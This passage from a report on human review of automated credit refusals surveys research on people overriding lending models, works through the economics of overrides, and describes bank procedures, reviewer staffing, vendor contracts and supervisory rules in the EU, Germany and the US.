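A score can also change how much weight people give to risk. For *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen had 2,140 laypeople make simulated decisions on pretrial release and government loans. In the loan setting, the model made participants more averse to risk, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. A bank reviewer might likewise consider a 16% default risk acceptable for someone with a new permanent job if she saw no score, but too high if her screen showed "584, refuse".

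Online workers have no training in credit and no career at stake, so these effects may be larger or smaller among bank staff. Their inability to judge when a model is wrong is harder to dismiss, because the German and Italian professionals also failed to benefit from good advice.

### Lenders who know the borrower

Human judgement did better in a field experiment on trade credit, which a supplier grants when it lets a business customer pay later. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with Credit2B, a company whose neural network gave suppliers a credit score and a recommended credit line for each customer. They randomly gave half of 428 suppliers a slider for moving the recommended amount up or down, with instructions to use their "expertise and private information".

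The gap between what suppliers lent and what the model recommended grew 18% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. Over the next two months, payment defaults also fell 13% more for suppliers with the slider, and fewer of their loans went to debt collectors.

Almost all the improvement came from customers that were private companies with no public accounts or social media presence. For other customers, suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it. Apparently, the model could learn enough about a customer from public sources, and a supplier's own knowledge helped where those sources were empty. For example, one supplier's recorded comment was that a customer had promised to pay eventually because the supplier had given it 45 days from the beginning.

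Suppliers also raised credit lines by larger amounts than they cut them. This matters for the review of refusals, where the reviewer has to find good borrowers whom the model underrates. Earlier research focused on whether lenders could spot bad borrowers whom a model overrates, partly because researchers can rarely observe how rejected applicants would have fared with credit.

Some suppliers seem to have used their discretion to accept more risk and win sales, rather than to predict repayment. In the 2019 draft, the slider led to worse payment records among customers whom many suppliers were competing for, but total orders grew 68% more for suppliers with the slider. The abstract of the published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), reports lower credit risk and higher orders overall, with stronger effects in competitive markets, but does not mention the worse payment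 records.

The study compares more discretion with less, since suppliers without the slider could often depart from the model too. It followed loans for only two months, and the researchers had not registered in advance which groups of customers they would compare. One of the researchers sat on Credit2B's advisory board. A supplier that deals with a customer every month also knows far more about that customer than a bank employee who opens a stranger's file and has to get any private information from the applicant.

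*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a more recent study of a company in China that lends to small businesses, supports the same conclusion. According to the researchers' slides, *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026), employees made the lending decisions alone from 2016 to 2020, software made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and employees have since made them based on the software's recommendations. Employees added more profit beyond the software's recommendations when they used more soft information (facts that do not fit easily into a database), and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

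The researchers could examine this information directly because employees wrote comments on the applications. A discussant's slides, *Discussion* (2026), list categories of this information, including business prospects, family support, referrals and explanations of lawsuits or cash flow. A consumer who asks for a review might offer similar facts, such as a parent who will help with the instalments. But the comments are imperfect evidence of what caused a decision, because an employee may write more about an applicant she already wants to approve.

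### Replacing the underwriter

In another field experiment, a large US car lender introduced automated underwriting in 2013 and randomly sent each application either to the software or to an employee, so the two decided on comparable loans without working together. In *Rise of the Machines* (2021), Jansen, Nguyen and Shams analysed about two million applications from 4,000 dealerships, which led to some 140,000 loans.

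The software's loans were 2.7 percentage points more profitable than the employees' loans (10.2% in relative terms), and their default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower (6.8% in relative terms). Their interest rates were also 0.44 percentage points higher on average. Part of the extra profit therefore came from borrowers paying more, and for them a cheaper loan from an employee was not a mistake.

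Employees made some of their worst decisions on loans just below a lending limit. If a loan to a high-risk borrower exceeded 125% of the car's value, the lender required an exception and a higher interest rate. Employees approved riskier borrowers just below this limit, where they could offer a more attractive price and were more likely to win the business from competing lenders. After 36 months, the software's loans in this range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the employees' loans.

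The published version, *Rise of the Machines*, reports that employees and software performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but that employees did much worse on complex and risky ones. This seems to contradict a common argument for human review. The Berlin research institute HIIG, for example, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases.

The two findings can be compatible because cases can be difficult for different reasons. Jansen and colleagues measured complexity by the size of the error they expected in predicting default. A reviewer does not necessarily predict better just because the prediction is hard, and many interacting numbers may overwhelm her. When a case is ambiguous because a fact is missing, she can telephone the applicant or the applicant's employer. But when the fact is in the file and only its weight is uncertain,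 the experiment gives the bank little reason to expect a better answer from her.

The lender's software is now more than a decade old, so the size of its advantage is a historical finding. Its good results also came from fairly normal times. Khoei found that during the COVID-19 pandemic, default rates on automated car loans worsened substantially compared with those on loans approved by people. The effect was strongest among higher-risk borrowers, whose jobs and incomes the pandemic was more likely to disrupt. A model trained on earlier years had no examples of such a shock. An employee who knew that restaurants had closed could consider this when reviewing a waiter's application, before anyone had retrained the model.

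Neither study shows what happens when a person reviews the software's refusals. Jansen and colleagues compared employees who decided every application themselves with software that also decided every application. A reviewer who saw only the score might add nothing, however skilled she was, but even a poor underwriter might correct some errors if she reviewed only applicants with new evidence.

### How managers change ratings

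At some banks, people routinely adjust a model's result. *Managers versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) examined 37,449 ratings of 4,414 business customers at a large US bank from 2010 to 2018. A scorecard first rated each borrower's risk, with 15 as the highest, and a manager then reviewed the rating and could change it.

Managers often changed ratings, sometimes by a lot, in some cases from 7 to 13. Most changes were towards higher risk. If the same pattern held for consumer loans, reviewing all ratings would produce more refusals than approvals. Letting only refused applicants request a review avoids this effect, since their result can hardly get worse.

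The study does not show whether the managers were right. It excludes defaults from the analysis because only 359 occurred in the data and banks often renegotiate business loans before a default happens. The managers' frequent changes are therefore evidence that they used their discretion, but not that they corrected mistakes.

Harding and Vasconcelos also trained algorithms to predict the managers' final ratings, with more than 95% accuracy. The algorithms used financial data and softer information from the bank's databases, such as assessments of how well a borrower's business was managed. Where a manager's judgement follows from such records, the bank could build it into the scorecard. However, the 95% includes ratings that managers left unchanged, so the algorithms did not necessarily predict 95% of the changes. Ratings also varied between managers in ways that the borrowers' circumstances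 did not fully explain, which is the inconsistency that critics of human review fear.

| Study | Who decided | What they could add to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 professionals in an online experiment | Nothing beyond the model's data | No better with advice than without it |
| Costello and colleagues | 428 suppliers granting trade credit | Knowledge of their customers | 13% larger fall in payment defaults |
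| Jansen and colleagues | Employees of a US car lender | They worked without the software | 6.8% lower default rate for the software |
| Harding and Vasconcelos | Managers at a US bank | Further financial and soft information | Mostly higher risk ratings, of unknown accuracy |

### Incentives, workload and presentation

Private information helps only if reviewers have a reason to use it well. At the car lender, employees who wanted to win business approved too many risky loans just below the threshold. At the bank Harding and Vasconcelos studied, loan officers looked for new business and were judged by the number of deals, while the managers who set the ratings were responsible for how much risk the bank took. This separation limits conflicts of interest, but a manager judged only by risk has little to gain from improving a borrower's rating. Neither bonuses for volume nor penalties for defaults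 reward reviewers for judging refusals correctly.

Loyalty to the employer can have a similar effect even without a bonus. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who generally put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The interviewees also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a model and for feedback on whether their decisions had been correct. A bank can give this feedback for approved loans but not easily for refusals, because it never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

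Workload is less well researched. Jansen and colleagues think that people's limited capacity to analyse complex problems explains part of their result, but they did not vary the number of files per employee. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, every participant judged the same number of pairs. A reviewer with two minutes per file plausibly confirms more refusals than one with 15, but these studies do not measure the effect of the extra time.

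The order in which a reviewer sees the evidence may matter too. If she reads the file and records her own view before seeing the score, the score cannot influence that view. Green and Chen tested this arrangement in 2019, along with others that explained the model's estimate or gave participants feedback. The presentation affected behaviour and in some cases improved accuracy, but participants did not learn under any of the arrangements to rely on the model more when it was accurate than when it was not.

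Explanations don't guarantee that reviewers will correct the model's mistakes either. The professionals in Germany and Italy saw a grade for each characteristic, which the researchers derived from LIME. The generic model's nationality grade moved choices towards German applicants, although a careful user could have ignored the grades for gender and nationality and used the rest. A breakdown of the score helps a reviewer most when she has something to compare it with. She can check "Open default, −35" against a receipt, but without one the entry may only make the refusal look better founded.

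Simply encouraging reviewers to question a model's recommendations may help. Loan officers in Tian Lu's field experiment, *The Power of Disagreement*, made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to do this than when they were encouraged to accept the recommendations. Lu discusses the experiment in an interview in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The result fits the idea that automation bias is partly a habit that employers can influence. But more disagreement is not always better, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment disagreed often and gained nothing from it.

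These findings may not hold for language models that assist reviewers. The Joint Research Centre used random forests, which combine many decision trees, and Credit2B used a neural network that produced scores and credit lines. A language model could summarise an applicant's letter and draft reasons for upholding a refusal. A reviewer might then rely on the summary instead of the letter and miss a fact the model left out. Or she might check the summary more carefully than she would a score, because she can compare its claims with the file. Experiments with such assistants are needed to find out which happens more often.

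### When do overrides pay?

A reviewer can correct most of a model's mistakes and still lose the bank money. Suppose a bank reviews 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong because the applicants are much safer than their scores suggest. The reviewer reverses 70 of these. She also mistakenly reverses 45 of the 900 correct refusals. The bank gains an average of €400 from each right reversal and loses an average of €600 from each mistaken one:

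70 × €400 − 45 × €600 = €1,000

These amounts fit the earlier assumption that the bank earns €500 on a good loan and loses €4,500 on a bad one. Under that assumption, the bank gains an average of €400 on loans with a 2% default risk and loses an average of €600 on loans with a 22% risk.

If the reviewer makes 54 mistaken reversals instead of 45, the bank loses €4,400. Her error rate among the correct refusals has risen only from 5% to 6%, but there are nine times as many correct refusals as wrong ones. In general, overrides pay if the share of them that are right exceeds

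loss / (gain + loss) = 600 / (400 + 600) = 60%

With 45 mistaken reversals, 70 out of 115 are right, or about 61%. With 54, it is 70 out of 124, or about 56%.

The result also depends on which refusals reach the reviewer. In every row of the table except the second, she reverses 70% of wrong refusals and 5% of correct ones.

| Refusals reviewed | Wrong refusals among them | Right reversals | Mistaken reversals | Result for the bank |
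|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 70 | 45 | €1,000 gain |
| 1,000, with a 6% error rate | 100 | 70 | 54 | €4,400 loss |
| 1,000, with a more accurate model | 40 | 28 | 48 | €17,600 loss |
| 200, at the applicants' request | 60 | 42 | 7 | €12,600 gain |

When the model improves, the same reviewer does more harm than good, because she has fewer mistakes to catch and more correct refusals that she might wrongly overturn. A bank that introduces a better model should therefore not assume its old override rate is still appropriate.

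The last row assumes that applicants with a false entry or a relevant new fact are more likely to ask for a review. Wrong refusals then make up 30% of the reviewed files instead of 10%, and most of the reviewer's overrides are right. She also reads 200 files instead of 1,000. At €10 per review, 1,000 reviews cost €10,000 and turn the bank's €1,000 gain into a €9,000 loss, while 200 reviews cost €2,000 and leave a gain of €10,600. But 58 of the 100 wrongly refused applicants stay refused, because 40 did not ask for a review and the reviewer missed 18 of the 60 who did.

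These results leave out the applicants' interests. With 54 mistaken reversals, the bank loses €4,400 and might want to abolish the review, even though 70 people get loans that it should not have refused them. A loan approved by mistake can still benefit the borrower. At a default risk of 22%, about 42 of the 54 borrowers would repay, but the other 12 would end up with a debt they cannot pay and a worse credit record. The review's value to society depends on how much the loans benefit those who repay and how much defaulting harms the rest. The legal duty to provide a review under the Consumer Credit Directive applies whether or not the review is profitable.

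### Do oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

Green used findings like these to criticise the law. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argued that they rest on the untested assumption that people can do what the policies ask. He wrote that people mostly cannot, so the policies create a false sense of security. They let authorities adopt faulty or controversial systems on the grounds that a person makes the final decision, and let authorities and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm these systems cause.

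A bank could use human review in the same way. Suppose its model underrates all recent immigrants, and critics demand that the bank withdraw the model. The bank replies that any refused applicant can ask for a review. If reviewers see the model's score and defer to it, they correct few mistakes, but offering reviews still makes the model easier to defend. When a wrong refusal becomes public, the bank can blame the reviewer who confirmed it.

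Green would require institutions to show that an algorithm is appropriate for a decision before they use it, and to provide empirical evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the proposal through a democratic process.

One reply is that his criticism applies more to oversight of a system than to review of an individual case. Much of the evidence concerns people who try to improve a prediction using the same data as the model. An employee who compares a receipt with an entry in a bureau report has an easier task, because she only has to establish whether a debt has been paid. Costello and colleagues' results partly support this distinction, since discretion helped when the lender had information that the model lacked. But reviews often involve less clear-cut facts, such as a new job, and then the reviewer again has to estimate a risk.

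Defenders of review can also point out that if it were abolished, lenders would still use scores, and the applicant with 584 points would lose her chance to have someone read her receipt. Green's argument shows that a right to review cannot replace checks on the model itself. EU law does not treat it as a replacement, because the AI Act will also require providers of credit models to examine their training data for bias. The danger lies in how banks and regulators use the review team as an argument.

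His demand for evidence is compatible with keeping the right to human review. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the combined results of people and models, reviewing overrides for bias, and giving reviewers clear guidelines, instead of relying on individual employees to notice discrimination. A public vote on each bank's credit model would be impractical, but a supervisor could ask a lender to show that its reviewers find errors before accepting their review as a safeguard. The lender would need a set of refusals for which it already knows the right answer, and many banks would have to create one.

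## How do banks organise human review?

A bank that refuses thousands of applications a month needs a fixed procedure for people who object. The procedure must specify who opens a contested file, what that employee sees, how much they may change and who corrects the record afterwards.

In bulk lending, banks seem to review few refusals unless someone asks. The Regional Court of Bayreuth found in April 2025 that banks regularly refuse consumers because of a poor credit score without checking further, since individual reviews are costly. *Automated Credit Advice for Retail Customers* (Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ, 2026) reports this ruling and two more cautious ones, in which the higher regional courts in Munich and Nuremberg would not infer from banks' general practice that a score had decided a particular application.

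Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ also interviewed experts, including staff of TeamBank and VR-Bank Memmingen, two German cooperative banks. They tried to interview an online credit platform but were unable to. The interviews concerned credit advice rather than contested refusals, so they provide little information about how a particular bank handles a complaint. The bank in the running example is invented, and its procedure combines legal duties with supervisors' rules.

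### One request, from notice to correction

Suppose the applicant with 584 points asks for €10,000 to buy a used car, and the bank refuses. The notice names the open default and the creditor, gives a reference number, and offers a link, a telephone number and a postal address for contesting the result. All three must lead to people who can start a review. She will probably write "I paid this debt last year" rather than request human intervention under Article 18(8), so branch and hotline staff must recognise such a message as a request for human review.

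She uploads her receipt on Tuesday. The bank must check that the request comes from her, because a stranger could otherwise use a review to learn her income and debts. She already proved her identity when she applied, so her login and the reference number should be enough. Demanding a certified copy of her passport would mainly deter people with good reasons to complain.

An employee then decides who should handle the request. This applicant disputes a fact, so her case goes to someone who can check credit bureau data. An applicant with a new job needs a reviewer who is authorised to judge credit risk, and one who objects to the use of her postcode needs an answer from the people responsible for the model.

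The bank suspends the consequences of its decision during the review where possible, which is easiest for existing customers. If the system cuts an overdraft limit from €3,000 to €500 and the customer objects, the bank can keep the old limit in place until the review ends so that her rent payment doesn't fail. After refusing an application, the bank has less to suspend. It can keep the application open so that the applicant doesn't have to apply again, but it can't make a car dealer wait for the loan. The bank also has good reason to keep some measures in force, such as a block on a card that a thief may be using.

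On Wednesday, the reviewer gets a file with the application, the bureau report, the breakdown of the score, the model version, the results of the policy rules, the notice and the receipt. The bureau report must be the one the bank used on Monday. If the bureau has since corrected the entry, a new report shows no default, and the reviewer cannot tell why the bank refused the loan. *MaRisk* (2026), the minimum requirements for risk management from the German financial regulator BaFin, requires banks to keep business and control records for five years in a form that a knowledgeable outsider can follow. The GDPR limits how long a bank may store personal data about people it refused, but the storage period should at least cover the time in which they are likely to object.

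The reviewer compares the creditor, account number, amount and date on the receipt with the bureau's entry. A receipt for €400 doesn't show that a debt of €1,400 was settled. Because people can forge receipts, she may also ask for the bank statement that shows the payment, or call the former creditor. Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ derive a similar check from the GDPR's principle of accuracy, which may require a bank to compare data from a credit database with what the customer supplied, and to keep written rules for resolving differences.

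With the debt marked as settled, the model returns 619 points. The reviewer still has to check whether the applicant can afford the instalments, because the system may have stopped at the failed cut-off without doing so. This check can uncover facts that count against her. Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ's interviews indicate that human advisers find obligations that customers have overlooked, such as small instalment payments. When the reviewer telephones, the applicant remembers a sofa she is paying off at €40 a month. The reviewer adds this payment to her expenses, and the loan is still affordable.

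She may approve loans of up to €20,000, so she approves this one on Thursday. BaFin requires banks to describe clearly each decision-maker's powers and limits, and any use of automated models. If a loan needs two votes and they differ, the bank must refuse it or move the decision to a higher level. Moving it up is better for contested refusals, so a reviewer who thinks the refusal was wrong but lacks the authority to reverse it should pass the file upwards with her recommendation.

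The bank replies to the applicant that it has accepted her receipt and approved the loan at the interest rate for 619 points. If the reviewer had upheld the refusal, the reply would have had to address the receipt, for instance by pointing out that it belonged to a different account with the same creditor.

Correcting the records takes longer than approving the loan. The reviewer marks the debt as settled in both the customer database and the application file. She leaves the original 584 in the log so that the bank can later show what happened. She also reports the error to the bureau, because the bank cannot change the bureau's file. Until the bureau corrects it, its next data delivery could restore the old entry in the bank's database, so the database has to protect the correction.

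The reviewer also sends a short report to the model owner, the employee responsible for the scoring model. The model owner searches the month's refusals for open debts reported by the same creditor and finds 22. Six of these applicants would have passed without the entry. The bank asks all six whether they still owe the money, although none has complained. The search also helps the bank meet BaFin's requirement to detect and clean up weaknesses in the data that its models use.

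### Automatic refusal or referral?

A bank can also refer applications just below the cut-off to an employee, for example those in a referral band of 580 to 599 points. BaFin requires banks to specify the products, customer segments and limits for which they permit automated decisions, and a referral band is one way to set such a limit.

Reviewing the refusals in the band is expensive. Suppose 6,000 of a bank's 30,000 monthly refusals fall within the band and an officer needs 12 minutes to review each one. The reviews would take 1,200 hours a month, or about nine full-time employees working 130 hours each. The applicant with 584 points would be in the band, but a review would help her only if the officer asked about the open default.

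The software could instead show an applicant the recorded default before refusing her because of it, and let her upload a receipt. This would also cover applicants below the band, such as someone with 570 points whose corrected score would be 605. An employee would have to review only the files in which the applicant disputes the entry.

A referral band is more useful for people for whom the model works badly, such as a nurse who has just moved from abroad and has almost no credit history. An officer can ask her for an employment contract and foreign bank statements before the bank refuses her. But the lower edge of the band is also a cut-off, so a similar nurse with 579 points gets an automatic refusal. A band can therefore reduce the number of contested refusals but can't replace a review on request.

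### Who reviews, and when does she see the score?

German banks normally separate the department that brings in loans from the one that gives an independent second vote, up to and including the management board. However, BaFin lets banks skip the second vote for loans that pose little risk, which usually include standardised retail loans. The second-vote rule therefore doesn't require a bank to have a separate team review a refused €10,000 car loan. Credit decisions must still be impartial and free of conflicts of interest, such as a private relationship between the borrower and the decision-maker.

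A separate review team has no earlier decision to defend, and its members soon learn how credit bureaus make mistakes. The team that handles ordinary applications knows the products and current lending policy better. A medium-sized bank could combine these advantages by having a few experienced loan officers spend part of the week on reviews, barred from reviewing their own decisions. In a very small bank, two officers could review each other's contested decisions.

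The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators as letter SR 26-2, calls for "effective challenge" of models by experts. These experts need to be able to criticise a model, with enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. The guidance is about checking models, but a team that reviews credit decisions also needs standing. If the head of sales can ignore its reports, the bank will correct individual refusals but keep making the same mistake.

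The bank also decides what the reviewer sees on her screen, and in what order. She already knows that the application was refused, because she is reviewing a contested refusal, but the bank can have her answer the factual question before she sees the score. In the case of the applicant with the receipt, the bank would first show the reviewer the receipt and the bureau's entry and ask whether the debt is settled. It would show her the score of 584, the cut-off and the breakdown only after she had recorded her answer.

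When the dispute is about a new job, the reviewer needs the score to decide, because a permanent contract may make up for a shortfall of 16 points but not one of 150. She can still record the new facts, and how well the documents support them, before she sees the score. Experiments give only limited support for recording the facts first.

### Overrides in both directions

Credit managers speak of a low-side override when an employee approves an applicant who scores below the cut-off, and a high-side override when the employee refuses one who scores above it. BaFin defines overrides more broadly, as direct interventions in a model's input, an intermediate result or the final result. By this definition, the reviewer arguably makes an override when she marks the debt as settled, even though the model then approves the loan under its usual criteria.

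A bank should count decisions changed by a data correction separately from decisions based on the reviewer's judgement. Suppose 300 of 1,200 reviews end in an approval, 200 because an entry was corrected and 100 because the reviewer gave weight to a new fact. The bank can use only the 100 to assess how well its reviewers judge risk, because the other 200 resulted from faults in the data.

Reason codes make this distinction possible. A bank might use the following set.

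| Reason code | Direction | Evidence the file must contain |
|---|---|---|
| False entry corrected | Either | Receipt, bank statement or the creditor's confirmation |
| Record belongs to another person | Either | Identity data compared with the bureau's file |
| Income the model did not count | Approval | Employment contract or payslips |
| Past arrears with a cause that has ended | Approval | Proof that income fell and has recovered |
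| Debt missing from the application | Refusal | Statement or contract showing the debt |
| Suspected fraud | Refusal | Written finding by the fraud team |

Reviewers need to take care with the code for past arrears, because applicants may explain missed payments by disclosing health data, which a bank may not use in a consumer credit assessment. If an applicant says she missed payments while she was in hospital, the reviewer can record that her income fell for four months and has recovered, without mentioning the illness.

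The table has no code for "overall impression", because such a code would let an employee refuse someone because of their accent, or approve a friend. High-side overrides, in which an employee refuses an applicant the model approved, deserve particular suspicion because the applicant may not learn that a person reversed the model's decision.

Supervisors in the Gulf states have published unusually specific rules on overrides. CBUAE, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, requires banks to document and justify each override of a model's inputs or outputs and to have it approved at the appropriate level. The risk management function must review overrides by business units before they take effect. Banks also may not ignore an approved model's output just because it falls short of commercial expectations. If a bank had 100 judgement overrides a month and a risk officer spent ten minutes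 on each, the reviews would take about 17 hours a month. That is a small amount of time for a check on sales pressure, but the review could delay a loan by a day or more.

Overrides also distort what a bank learns about its model. *Model Management Best Practices*, from the US credit-scoring company FICO, explains that effective overrides above the cut-off can make the accounts just above it perform better than they would have otherwise. Suppose the cut-off is 600 and 200 applicants score between 600 and 609. Their average default risk is 10%, so the bank should expect 20 defaults. Employees refuse 50 of them who have an average risk of 22%, which removes 11 expected defaults. Of the 150 who get loans, nine default, or 6%. A bank that overlooked the overrides might conclude that its cut-off was too strict and lower it, although applicants below 600 have a risk of more than 10%.

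A bank can make the reverse mistake below the cut-off. If only six of 100 people approved through low-side overrides default, the reviewers have chosen well, but other people with similar scores may not be as safe. The Central Bank of Bahrain's rules for credit ratings require banks to identify overrides and track their performance separately. Banks must also have guidelines on who is responsible for approving overrides of a model's ratings.

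Banks can limit overrides by loan amount or score, or cap the number of overrides. A limit on the amount is reasonable because a larger loan can cause a larger loss. A minimum score is harder to justify when the applicant's data contain errors. Someone with two false entries may have only 540 points and still be entitled to a correction.

A cap on the number of overrides is worse. If the bank allowed approvals in only 5% of its 1,200 reviews, reviewers could approve at most 60 applicants, and at least 140 of the 200 with a proven false entry would stay refused. A bank concerned about frequent overrides can instead set a threshold at which a manager examines the reasons. Reviewers may have been careless, a credit bureau may have delivered bad data, or the model may be out of date.

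### When the score comes from a bureau or vendor

A bank that buys its scores from a credit bureau depends on the bureau for much of the reviewer's file. If the bureau sends only a score of 584, the reviewer can still approve the loan on her own assessment, but she has to guess how much the false entry affected the score.

BaFin requires banks to form their own opinion of default risk, to use their own information and not to rely exclusively on external credit assessments. A bank would struggle to meet this requirement if it refused applicants solely because a purchased score was too low. If it also checked income and existing debts under its own rules, it could argue that it had formed its own opinion, even if no employee looked at the file.

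Much of what a reviewer needs has to be in the contract, because the bank can't easily obtain it once a dispute has begun.

| Contract term | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The bureau supplies the entries and main factors behind each score | The reviewer sees 584 but not the open default |
| It keeps the report and model version used for each decision | After an update, nobody can reconstruct the refusal |
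| A named contact answers disputes within, for example, three working days | The car is gone before the bureau replies |
| The bureau recalculates the score after a correction | The reviewer knows that the debt is settled but not that the score is 619 |
| The vendor's software accepts manual decisions | The reviewer has authority on paper but cannot enter an approval |
| The vendor announces changes to the model in advance | The bank's explanations and override rules describe an old version |
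| The contract restricts the vendor's own use of applicants' data | The vendor may train its products on the data without a valid legal basis |

A small bank may lack the bargaining power to get all of this from a large bureau. It could still ask applicants for the report that the bureau must give them on request, but this moves the work to the person with the complaint and delays the review.

The last row of the table also affects who must answer the applicant. According to Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ, a vendor that processes data only on the bank's instructions is a processor and needs a data-processing agreement with the bank. A vendor that uses the data to improve its own systems becomes a controller, with its own duties towards the applicant. If the bank and the vendor jointly determine the purposes and essential means of the processing, they are joint controllers and must agree who handles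 requests from the people concerned. Without clear terms, the bank and the vendor may each refer the applicant with the receipt to the other.

BaFin's outsourcing rules also require the bank to monitor the provider's work, using set criteria such as performance indicators if the outsourcing is material. Contracts should restrict subcontracting and require the provider to inform the bank of it. The bank must still be able to access its own data if the provider becomes insolvent. Buying a ready-made score doesn't necessarily count as outsourcing, so these rules may not produce the contract terms that the bank's reviewers need.

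In its guidance on purchased models, the US Federal Reserve accepts that a vendor may withhold its code, data or method, but still expects sound practice to include understanding the model's design, development data and performance. The bank should also compare the model's predictions with actual results. It can use this analysis to support an overlay, which is an adjustment applied to many outputs at once. For example, if a credit bureau had failed to process a batch of settled debts, a bank could temporarily disregard the entries from that batch.

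### How many reviewers does a bank need?

Suppose a bank gets 100,000 applications a month and refuses 30% of them. If 4% of the refused applicants object and each review takes 35 minutes, the bank has to handle

100,000 × 0.30 × 0.04 = 1,200 cases

1,200 × 35 / 60 = 700 hours

An employee has about 130 hours a month for casework after holidays, illness, training and meetings. The bank therefore needs about 5.4 full-time reviewers (700 / 130). The 4% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

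| Refused applicants who object | Cases a month | Hours | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 175 | 1.3 |
| 2% | 600 | 350 | 2.7 |
| 4% | 1,200 | 700 | 5.4 |
| 8% | 2,400 | 1,400 | 10.8 |
| 15% | 4,500 | 2,625 | 20.2 |

At €40 an hour, the 700 hours cost €28,000 a month, or about €23 per review but only 28 cents per application. This cost gives the bank an incentive to make objecting harder, because a clearer notice and a simpler form raise the contest rate, while hiding the contact route lets the bank manage with fewer reviewers. A low contest rate may therefore mean that applicants are satisfied or that they don't know how to object.

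Rounding down to five reviewers creates a backlog. In 650 hours a month, they complete about 1,114 cases and leave 86 unfinished. After six months, more than 500 people are waiting, and a new request takes about two weeks to reach a reviewer. Six reviewers can complete about 1,337 cases a month, 137 more than usually arrive. If a faulty data delivery led to 400 additional requests, they would still need almost three months to catch up. Identifying the faulty entries and recalculating all the affected scores together would be quicker.

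Some cases also take much longer than others. The average of 35 minutes could consist of 70% simple cases that take 20 minutes and 30% difficult ones that take 70. If the bank enforced 35 minutes as a limit, reviewers would have too little time for the cases in which the evidence conflicts. If the bank let applicants correct simple errors online, half of the remaining cases might be difficult, which would raise the average to 45 minutes. Even if the number of cases fell from 1,200 to 900, the bank would then need 675 hours, only 25 fewer than before.

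BaFin requires banks to match their staff numbers to internal needs, business activities and risk, and to employ people with the necessary knowledge and experience. It sets no ratio of reviewers to refusals. Training reviewers may be harder than hiring enough of them, since Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ cite research that found lenders' employees had a limited understanding of automated systems and too little technical expertise.

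### What banking supervisors expect

Banking supervisors assess automated lending mainly for risk. A loan that a reviewer wrongly approves can default and cause a loss in the bank's accounts, but a supervisor who looks only at the loan portfolio will not find wrong refusals, because they cause no such loss.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, combined prudential aims and consumer protection in its *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* (2020). In its published feedback on the guidelines, the EBA clarified that banks may use automated models such as scorecards for small loans, subject to conditions. *Creditworthiness Assessment Model*, an Open Risk Manual wiki entry based on the guidelines, lists what banks should document: the method, assumptions and input data, ways to detect and prevent bias, and how they use the output in decisions.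 Banks should also monitor how automated decisions affect the overall quality of the portfolio. Expert judgement, critical analysis and quantitative limits belong in the regular framework for credit decisions, where a bank can define its reviewers' powers.

The EBA has not written separate rules on human review in response to the AI Act. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector* reports that in November 2025 the EBA saw no significant contradictions between the Act and banking law, and no immediate need for new or revised guidelines. For 2026 and 2027 it planned to promote a common approach among supervisors. Banks will have to work out for themselves how many reviewers they need and how quickly those reviewers must reply.

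Supervisors have found weaknesses in the data that reviewers and models share. According to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*, the European Central Bank found only a few firms that effectively applied data management standards and adapted them to AI models. If a bank can't trace where an entry came from, a reviewer will struggle to correct it in every database, even with a receipt as evidence.

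In Germany, BaFin's rules on models expressly cover AI and models from third parties, including those used to grant loans. Banks must set rules for how they use the results, including overrides where relevant, and regularly validate the models. A model counts as explainable if the bank can show how its inputs and outputs are connected. This standard serves the bank's own risk management, and meeting it doesn't guarantee that an applicant will understand why she was refused. The rules exclude models covered by the EU's capital requirements regulation, which has its own provisions for them.

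BaFin's audit rules may improve human review more than its rules on models do. A bank's internal auditors must examine all activities and processes, in principle within three years, and less important ones within five. They need written procedures to audit against, and these must include rules that ensure compliance with legal requirements such as data protection. If the auditors check some files, they should notice if a review team exists only in a policy document.

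SR 26-2, the guidance for American banks, is less demanding. It replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026, and regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance covers validation, monitoring and overlays but has no section on overrides in individual cases.

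The guidance's definition of a model also leaves out parts of the lending process. It covers a statistical credit score if the method is complex enough, but not a fixed rule that rejects everyone in insolvency proceedings. The guidance excludes generative AI too, because the technology is new and changes quickly. If a bank has a language model summarise applicants' letters for its reviewers, the regulators let the bank's own risk management decide which controls are appropriate.

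## How can a regulator or court tell whether a review was real?

A regulator or court usually examines a review months later and depends on the bank's own records. Occasionally the timing alone shows that no person reviewed the decision. In 2023, an Austrian energy supplier welcomed a new customer by e-mail and refused him within the same minute. Austria's data protection authority, Datenschutzbehörde (2025), concluded that no person could have checked documents, queried a database, made a decision and written a message so quickly. A longer interval proves much less, because a file can wait in a queue for two days before a reviewer confirms the refusal in ten seconds.

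### What the bank's records show

A useful log records what the reviewer did, as well as when the case opened and closed. For the applicant with 584 points, it might show that a reviewer opened the bureau report at 10:02 and the receipt at 10:04, marked the debt as settled at 10:09 and then recalculated the score. The software should write these entries automatically, because a form that the reviewer fills in at the end of the day shows only what she claims to have done. Reviewers should not be able to edit the entries.

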